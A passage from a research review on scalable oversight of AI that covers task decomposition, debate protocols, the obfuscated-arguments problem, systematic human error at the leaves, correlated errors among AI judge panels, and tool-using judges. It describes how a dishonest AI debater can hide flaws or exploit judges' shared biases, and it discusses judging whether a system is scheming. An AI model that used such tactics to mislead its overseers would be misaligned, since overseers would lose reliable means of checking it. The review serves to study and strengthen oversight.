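Some errors still recurred on the same moves. In an early test on 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both of two runs. In the full run, however, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than if their errors had been independent, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced these shared errors.

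In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that voting stopped helping on larger versions of a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time, and extra votes on those moves only confirm the wrong answer. With 11 pieces a side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces it raised the rate from 0% to 16%, and with 13 it didn't help.

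The trouble arose partly because each call saw only the current position, so the model could not notice a mistake from its consequences. When Pushkin and Abbé had it predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined overlapping predictions, success with 13 pieces rose to 76%. Splitting a task too finely can therefore remove information that would have exposed an error.

Both experiments tested how well models carry out steps, not how well they judge another system's work. The same arithmetic applies to judging, but a real overseer can rarely divide a question as cleanly as one move per call.

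### Does splitting help a judge in practice?

The evidence on actual judging is much less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition on questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

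Compared with having people answer the whole question without help, breaking it into parts raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required searching, 25 on questions about long stories and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It lowered accuracy by 42 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, perhaps because the participants were lay people who gave wrong answers to technical parts. The test covered only 122 questions from eight sources, so each figure depends on a small number of answers.

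The gain on stories also provides little evidence about human judgment. People received only 0.5% of the parts of those questions, so nearly all the improvement must have come from replacing their answers with the model's.

On three tests of whether an AI system was being deceptive, decomposition didn't help. The model had split the conversations by subject, so a conversation about gardening became a set of questions about gardening, none of them about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The judges could have answered every question correctly and still missed the deception. The split created this error of missing information, and neither more votes nor better judges of the individual questions would fix it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a review that discusses this result, calls it an open question which tasks can be split without losing the purpose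 of the evaluation.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, varied the evidence that came with each part. They took 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events, split them into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the passages in news articles relevant to each claim. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether the original rumours were true.

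| What the model saw | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third row is significantly better than the first, and there the researchers had given the model the right verdict on every part, which no real overseer has. The model did slightly worse with the same evidence but no verdicts than with the undivided rumour. On a second dataset, where the model received the parts without verdicts and with all the evidence repeated, macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688.

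The parts weren't easy to judge either. When Qwen called a part true or false and the part had a definite answer, it was right about 65% of the time. A rumour had about three parts on average, so if Qwen's errors were independent, it would get all three right only about 27% of the time.

Akhter and colleagues conclude that a judge that leaves doubtful parts "unverified" does less damage to the final verdict than one that guesses. Their results give this little support. When each part had its own evidence, a cautious model that left 35% of the parts unverified led to a macro-F1 of 0.584, compared with 0.596 for Qwen, which left 16% unverified. Both scores varied considerably between runs.

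An older result supports the same conclusion. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports a test in which each claim was split into two to four facts and accepted only if a document supported all of them. This hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy as a fact-checker but multiplied the cost by two to four. A modern model can read a short claim and a document in one go, so splitting the claim probably supplied little missing information.

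Some of the difficulty comes from steps that the leaf verdicts don't cover. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) separately measures errors in splitting a problem, solving the parts and merging the results. A mistake in one part often carried over into the final answer. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding an AI system for solving its subtasks doesn't show whether they were the right subtasks. If the system invented the subtasks itself, there is also no ground truth to check them against.

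Critiquing critiques may avoid the need to break a question into parts. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged answers, then critiques of answers, then critiques of critiques. An AI model correctly answered 46% of mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and those who critiqued the critiques were right 56% of the time. People at the higher levels also had more AI-written material, so the gain may reflect extra information rather than an easier question.

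### Flaws that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can also choose a split that hides the flaw in their argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes this happening in tests of recursive debate with people as debaters and judges. Both debaters could know that an argument was wrong without knowing which part was wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The standard example uses the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that this number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factors. At most two of the claims about ranges are false, since there are only two factors. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't tell which. Whichever range she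 picks, the dishonest debater splits it again, and the debate almost certainly ends at a leaf where the claim is true.

A judge who sees only that leaf has no reason to reject the argument. The quick test is evidence against it, but the test applies to the whole question and doesn't help anyone choose among the parts. Splitting the question has therefore left the judge with worse information.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They worry more about ordinary arguments. For every physics question they had studied, they could construct an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing a plausible subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the answer were wrong. Honest arguments looked much the same, because they were also long and a mistake in any step could have undermined them.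 To favour the honest side at a leaf, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers considered unreasonable to expect.

### Making the opponent estimate instead of search

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, and it is positive if she has the direction right and negative if she has it wrong. The debate continues with that subclaim, and at the last level human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

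Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice can't benefit from the flaw because she can't find it either, and Bob can still give her overall claim a low probability.

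The same move would let Bob defeat some honest arguments. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, modest doubts about each are enough to sink it. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

This must hold no matter which errors in the parts occur together. The number ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. In the earlier example, where all 20 parts had to be correct, ρ is 20. A 2% error rate per part could then make the conclusion wrong up to 40% of the time, with the maximum reached if no two parts were ever wrong together.

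An argument from many studies can be much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. To overturn the conclusion, a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable and she knows the answers to its parts. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable, with computing effort that isn't too much greater than hers. The bound on his effort contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts per split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so each split has to have only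 a few parts.

When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects correct claims along with false ones, so it avoids false approvals but makes false rejections. Beth Barnes objected to this in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement. She argued that a judge could always stay safe by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting honest arguments that are long and delicate. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. But she allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

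The original definition of the stability condition contained an error that affected the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

### Challenging a fragile argument directly

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice again splits her claim into parts, but she also states which parts are true. Bob can then either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or pick a part at random for the next round.

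If Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her claim when fewer than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it. If Bob picks one of the papers she counts at random and checks it, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single false one would overturn the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so he can reject that argument as too fragile.

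More generally, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level, and so at least 1/ρᵈ over a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 290 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability. By comparison, a three-level tree with 99 parts per split would have 970,299 leaves.

The protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. Bob's method works on every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which makes training harder. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that can only be asked questions, so a substantially better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people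 judge.

These guarantees assume that the judge decides each leaf correctly. If one apparent lie defeats Alice and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true leaves, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of 290 debates. Judging each leaf several times could remove that noise, but not errors that the judge makes every time.

### When the people at the leaves are wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, deals with these persistent errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε (epsilon), of questions, but nobody knows which. He then lets Bob overwrite the human answers on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. Alice can win only if her argument survives any errors Bob can choose, including those people actually make.

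Unlike voting, this protects against bias as well as noise, and nobody has to know the direction of the bias. But it again causes more false rejections, because Alice loses if her argument depends on a rare type of question, even if people answer that type well.

The fraction has little meaning until someone specifies which questions it covers. Suppose reviewers always misjudge one kind of timing bug, which comes up in 0.5% of ordinary review questions and so gives them a 0.5% error rate. If debaters learn to steer 60% of their debates towards this kind of bug, the reviewers will be wrong on 60% of the leaves they see, although they are no worse at their job. Irving therefore distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters produce. Researchers can observe the debaters' questions directly, but a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a low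 rate on those.

Bob also has to commit in advance to the answers he will overwrite, which is hard in practice because the list could be enormous. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Researchers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overwrite too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began, and Irving doesn't have a full solution to that.

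Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the proposal, asked how anyone could set ε. Checking it by experiment requires correct answers to compare with people's, and there are none for many important questions. He also worried that Bob could overwrite every answer relevant to a particular question, since those answers would cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions.

In reply, Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. For some questions, developers can roughly estimate the error rate by comparing ordinary answers with more accurate ones from larger teams with more expertise and time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the protocol became too strict to be useful and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It measures how strict the protocol can be while staying useful, not how often people are wrong. The first option can't detect mistakes that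 the larger team also makes.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Manipulation is the most serious problem for a debate because it produces errors in the direction the manipulator wants. An error rate measured in calm conditions may be too low for a judge facing a skilled debater.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a related condition in a method without an opposing debater. The final result must stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers used to reach it are wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the same condition. Counting errors only among the questions asked avoids the choice between two sets of questions, but the condition fails if people often get those questions wrong.

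No such protocol can correct a tree of subquestions that would give a bad answer even if somebody evaluated all of it. Irving notes that systematic human bias can cause this failure before debate is involved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore treats good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

### Parts that still need judgment

The theory also assumes that each leaf has a clear answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that this assumption often fails in AI safety research. Its main example is assessing whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. Part of that assessment might be judging how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model is to the new system. Experts may disagree about this even after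 reading everything, or they may share the same mistaken intuition.

Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. It is an open question whether the parts are easier to judge in safety research, and the results on rumours show that this can't be assumed.

An overseer can judge every part correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion. The researchers imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. An overseer who treats the papers as independent will be too confident.

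The error can be large. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, even though every paper reported its result correctly. When an AI system's developers mostly collect evidence that it is safe, this over-counting becomes a bias towards approval.

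Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make the problem worse, because there would be far more papers to combine, and copies of one model share the same training and may share the same blind spots. They argue that existing protocols don't handle dependence between the parts well, since most combine the parts by simple logic. Prover-estimator debate partly accounts for this dependence, because Bob can state how the subclaims in one split depend on each other. But the next round keeps only his probability for the chosen subclaim, so a connection between distant branches of the tree can go unnoticed.

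A shared assumption may also be hard to find by comparing papers two at a time, because a group of papers can be dependent even if the papers in every pair are independent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on predictions about related events, where the outcomes would show whether a system had combined its evidence correctly.

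## Does combining several overseers remove anything except noise?

Adding more overseers to a panel achieves little if they tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, ten papers that rely on one theory are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

### How far averaging can go

Suppose K judges score the same output. Each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ (a correlation here, unrelated to the fragility of an argument in the debate proofs). The variance of their total error is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average error:

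[Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) / K]

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, seven judges leave 0.5 + 0.5/7, or 57%, of a single judge's variance. Adding more judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below 50% of a single judge's.

| Correlation between judges' errors | 3 judges | 7 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 31% | 20% |
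| 0.5 | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 83% | 80% |

A panel of K judges with correlation ρ does as well as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges, which is a single judge's variance divided by the panel's. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added. Arbuzov's twelve judges, with a correlation of 0.9, do as well as about 1.1 independent ones.

The correlated part consists of errors that the judges share on particular outputs, perhaps because none of them has seen the failing test or because they all trust confident wording. A bias that is the same on every output doesn't appear in the variance, and averaging leaves it unchanged.

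### Repeating, combining and discussing

A developer can ask one judge several times, combine the verdicts of different judges, or let the judges talk to each other, and these methods remove different errors.

In the invented noise audit, two judges scored a proof and a piece of code that each deserved 51 points. Judge A's mean squared error was 265. Asking Judge A twice and averaging the scores lowers it only to 261, because repetition removes the occasion noise but not A's generosity or preference for proofs. Averaging one score from each judge gives 61 every time, which lowers the error to 100. The judges' opposite preferences cancel exactly, which would rarely happen with real judges, but the average is still 10 points too high because both judges overrate the work.

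A panel of different judges can therefore remove some of the bias a developer would get from using Judge A alone, but only the part that the judges don't share.

Discussion, unlike averaging, can pass evidence from one judge to another. It can also lead judges to copy each other, which makes their errors more correlated and a later vote less useful.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

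*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people taking the test would probably also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the best models for a panel may therefore pick models whose mistakes overlap most.

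These overlaps produce false approvals. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it approved wrong answers that matched its own. A second judge with the same misconceptions would approve them too.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula above to nine AI judges from seven companies. In three of the four tasks, the judges answered questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For these tasks, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. In the fourth, the judges picked the better of two AI answers.

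| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the first task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these cases, the judges wrongly called a pair a contradiction, so their shared errors partly reflected a bias in a predictable direction.

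Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Two judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 when the judges came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

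Comparison with the best single judge is a demanding test for panels, because a developer needs correct answers to know which judge is best. On the first task, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the majority vote beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Kohli uses this difference to explain why Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of small models did well. The judges ran on settings that suppress random variation, so the 4.5 points probably came from cancelling individual models' biases rather than reducing random noise.

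Kohli also estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three text tasks. This estimate favours people, because any mistake that most of them share is counted as the correct answer. It also uses ten people per item, while the AI panel had nine judges.

AI models' forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Averaging three forecasts leaves 85% of a single forecast's error variance when the correlation is 0.77, and 47% when it is 0.2. The size of the gap between models and people is uncertain because the human figures come from other studies, and because surprising events make everyone wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation for people too.

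The pattern also holds for judges that are given the correct answer. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small open models mark solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then formed every three-judge jury from the top five judges, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time. The difference of 0.06 points is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12. If the judges' errors had been independent, every one of these juries would have reached at least 96%.

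Adding a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with Jev Choice, a decision model. In a sample of 84 cases where Jev Choice was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 to 84, depending on the setting. On all seven sets of graded work, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, so treating their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have led to overconfidence.

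### What a vote adds to a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels as well as individual judges. They took 216 people who had each read a debate and answered alone, and sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They then calculated how each group would have voted before and after reading it. In the weighted vote, people who had stated more confidence counted for more.

| Rule | Before the debate | After the debate |
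|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Each row compares the same groups under the same rule before and after the debate, so the rise of 19.4 points comes from the debate, apart from any change that answering a second time would have produced anyway. Weighting adds about three points in each column, or only two of the 72 groups. The headline rise from 45.8% to 65.3% is therefore mostly an effect of debate.

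The vote made the effect of the debate look larger. The 216 people gained 13 points individually, but their groups gained 19. A majority vote pushes accuracy further from 50%, lowering it when most people are wrong and raising it when most are right. Everyone in the debate experiments averaged about 48% accuracy before the debate and 59% after. Three independent judges with those accuracies would reach 47% and 63% by majority vote, close to what the groups achieved.

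Voting didn't overcome a mistaken belief that most of a group shared. In groups where most people started with the wrong general belief, the majority vote was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. In groups where most people started with the correct belief, the vote's accuracy rose from 67% to 83%.

Weighting people's answers by confidence is reasonable, since their confidence after a debate partly predicted their accuracy. In a larger pool, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence.

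Discussion did not improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. They had all read the same debate, so they may have had little new evidence to share.

### Panels of AI judges

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues again instructed each judge to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. Every panel had a majority of one, which held the correct belief in half the panels and the mistaken belief in the other half. The panels of copies used only Claude Sonnet 4. For the mixed panels, Carro and colleagues used five models from three companies and also gave each judge an invented identity, with attributes such as religion and political party.

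| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
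| 3 mixed judges, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for free discussion are averages of the judges' individual answers, and the others are group decisions.

Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any rule. However, the design made a large gain unlikely, because a vote among copies with assigned beliefs mostly returns the majority's belief, and the researchers had made that belief wrong in half the panels. With seven copies, the majority vote after the debate was right 92% of the time when most judges held the correct belief and 21% of the time when most held the mistaken one. These results clearly show that voting preserves a shared bias, but they provide little evidence about panels whose members hold no assigned beliefs.

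These judges were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not the answers were correct. As a result, a judge who was assigned a mistaken belief but still reached the right answer gave it less weight in the vote.

Forcing the three copies to agree lowered accuracy by five points, a statistically significant drop. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. But the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which could explain up to four of the five points.

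Discussion helped only the mixed panels, and the gain was significant only with seven judges, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The debate before the discussion had lowered the seven-judge panels' accuracy by three points, though not significantly, so they ended three points above where they started. The gain comes from the discussion, since the judges didn't vote. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, and they can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the invented identities.

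The mixed panels may have gained because some members had information that others didn't use. Judges in these panels were the least likely to follow a mistaken assigned belief, so more of them were answering from what they knew. In seven-judge mixed panels, judges in the minority switched to the right answer 28% of the time when their belief was mistaken, and abandoned the right answer 11% of the time when their belief was correct. In panels of seven copies of the same judge, the figures were 9% and 17%.

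Laddha and colleagues found no such benefit. They had three judges criticise and revise each other's verdicts for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell whether the judges were different models or copies of one model.

### When judges know different things

When judges have different evidence, averaging their judgments loses much of the benefit of combining them. In the coin game, two forecasters each see a different toss. Averaging their forecasts lowers the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.094, which is only a quarter of the possible improvement, since someone who saw both tosses would score 0.

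The two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.5, even though neither knows anything the other does, because both forecasts are too low whenever two heads come up. A high correlation between errors therefore doesn't prove that judges know the same things. It limits how much they can gain from averaging, but not from sharing their evidence. In the forecasting tournament, too, simple averages mainly reduced noise, while prediction markets also improved information.

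The right voting rule can sometimes combine the evidence. Suppose the two tosses are instead two parts of a program, each of which works half the time, and the program is correct only if both parts work. Two reviewers each test a different part. Either reviewer alone would approve a third of the wrong programs, but if a program needs approval from both, they make no mistakes. One objection is enough to reject a program because it rests on a test that the other reviewer couldn't run.

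Requiring unanimous approval also makes a panel stricter when no judge has special knowledge. Suppose three judges with independent errors each approve 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. A majority vote approves 97% of the correct outputs and 22% of the wrong ones, while a unanimity rule approves 73% and 3%. If each judge approved 60% of the wrong outputs, a majority vote would approve 65% of them, which is another case where reducing noise increases false approvals.

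Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested a rule that accepts AI-written database queries only if all judges approve. They had 15 open models write queries for 82 requests and ran each query on ten test databases to check its results. The six best models then served as judges, in every possible committee of one to six members. Small unanimous committees of strong judges reduced false approvals while still passing many good queries, though results depended heavily on which models were included. Ullah and Serwadda prefer unanimity to majority voting for this task because a wrong query can corrupt later analysis without anyone noticing, whereas a person can still review a rejected one.

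When a panel must be unanimous, its strictest judge may in practice decide alone. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes an early system for checking test questions, in which three AI judges all had to approve each question. Two of them approved 99% and 92% of the questions, and the third approved only 36%, so the third effectively made the decisions. The researchers replaced the panel after giving ten candidate judges questions with planted defects, such as a wrong answer key. Every competent candidate caught all the planted defects, so one competent judge would have been enough to find them. The candidates disagreed only about subjective matters, such as whether a question was interesting.

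### Can a diverse jury resist manipulation?

The case for juries is strongest when an AI system learns to exploit its judge. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision. In a separate 2026 paper on recursive debate, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested juries partly in response to that paper.

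The argument depends on judges having different weaknesses. Suppose each of seven judges falls for 5% of misleading arguments. If their weaknesses are independent, only about one misleading argument in 5,000 will fool a majority. If they all have the same weaknesses, a majority will fall for 5%, just as one judge would. Even the lower rate may not be safe against a system that can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that work.

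The evidence on AI juries is discouraging because the judges tend to make the same errors. On Kohli's first task, individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and the majority vote of nine judges was wrong on 28%. A debater who could steer the jury towards items it gets wrong would have almost as many to choose from as with the best single judge. Many of the items were ambiguous, which probably increased the overlap in errors. But the judges' errors were just as correlated when they compared two AI answers, a task with definite correct answers.

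Another part of the argument, according to Carro and colleagues, is that a larger jury doesn't help if most of its members share a bias. The results with copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fit this. Mixed panels gained from discussion, which is some support for diversity. But the debaters in that experiment argued for fixed statements and weren't trained to exploit the judges, so the experiment measured average accuracy and not resistance to manipulation.

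Juries of people may do better, because their errors seem to be less correlated. The groups of three in the debate experiment did about as well as they would have if their errors had been independent. But the experiment balanced correct and mistaken beliefs, so it can't show how a jury would perform on a question most people get wrong.

### More votes or a better judge?

The best way to divide a fixed number of verdicts among answers depends on what the verdicts are for. Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 verdicts to estimate an AI system's average score. The true quality of its answers has a variance of 0.20, and the judge's noise has a variance of 0.05. One verdict on each of 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while five verdicts on each of 200 answers give 3.2 points. Judging more answers is better for this purpose because it averages out the differences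 between answers as well as the noise.

If several judges cost the same, the developer can also, without spending more, reduce the error from any one judge's severity by assigning each answer to one of them at random.

When every output needs its own decision, the developer can't save money by judging fewer outputs, and must choose between several cheap verdicts and one expensive verdict on each. If the cheap judges' errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, no number of cheap judges can match one judge with a variance below 0.5. A judge with a variance of 0.6 would be only slightly worse than six cheap judges, whose average has a variance of 0.58, so she is the better buy if her verdict costs much less than six cheap verdicts. This calculation leaves out constant bias.

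The published comparisons mostly favour one good judge over several similar ones. The best jury of small models in *SLMJURY* needed three verdicts to match one from Phi-4. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a five-judge jury of small models cost about 97% less than one of large models ($0.0019 per criterion instead of $0.064), but its decisions weren't equivalent to the large jury's. Spending the savings on more small judges would help only if their errors were different enough.

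A developer can also use cheap judges first and pay for a better one only on the items where they disagree. Disagreement was a useful warning on Kohli's first task, where the majority was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But the judges disagreed on 68% of the items, so the developer would have to send most of them to the better judge. The better judge would also never see the unanimous verdicts that were wrong, which were about one in eleven.

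*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that the value of another judge also depends on who is already on the panel. Suppose the first judge has an error variance of 1. Adding an equally good judge whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.9 lowers the variance of the average to 0.95. Adding a worse judge instead, with a variance of 1.5 but uncorrelated errors, lowers it to 0.63. An extra judge can even make a panel less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as the average member of Kohli's panel, but removing it raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points because its errors largely repeated those of other judges.

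## Do search, code execution and AI assistants give the overseer usable information?

A panel can't correct a mistake if none of its members has the evidence that would reveal it. Search, code execution or an AI assistant may supply that evidence. But without an opponent, the overseer has to decide what to check and what the results mean.

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title as the name for AI judges that carry out checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting files, and base their verdicts on the results. These judges therefore need both access to evidence and the ability to use it. The studies below measured accuracy or counted errors, so any conclusions about bias, missing information and noise are inferences.

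### Checks that settle the question

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging AI agents that operate desktop software. An AI judge read the agent's record of its actions and looked at screenshots, and it could ask for more screenshots. A checking program read the application's state, such as the contents of each spreadsheet cell. The AI judge agreed with human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, and the checking program agreed on 113.

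Some mistakes are hard to see in a screenshot. For example, if an agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result looks almost right.

The checking programs initially agreed with people about 85% of the time, only six points more than the AI judge, and reached 94% after automated debugging. A faulty checking program is perfectly consistent, so it will repeat its mistake on every similar task.

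Running code can counteract a bias as well as supply information. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 310 hard programming problems, each with a correct solution and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from guessing. The correct solutions came from an existing collection, so the judges may have preferred the style of AI-written code.

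With code execution, one judge's accuracy rose from 31% to 71% and another's from 38% to 72%. Removing the judges' preference for faulty solutions would only have raised their accuracy to 50%, so the other 20 points or so required information about which programs worked.

### Having a tool but not using it well

In the same study, a GPT-4o judge apparently knew many of the relevant facts but didn't use them when it simply had to pick the better answer. On long factual answers, web search raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%, but a longer prompt raised it to 78% without search. Among other things, the longer prompt had the judge write its own answer first. Adding search to that prompt gained only two more points.

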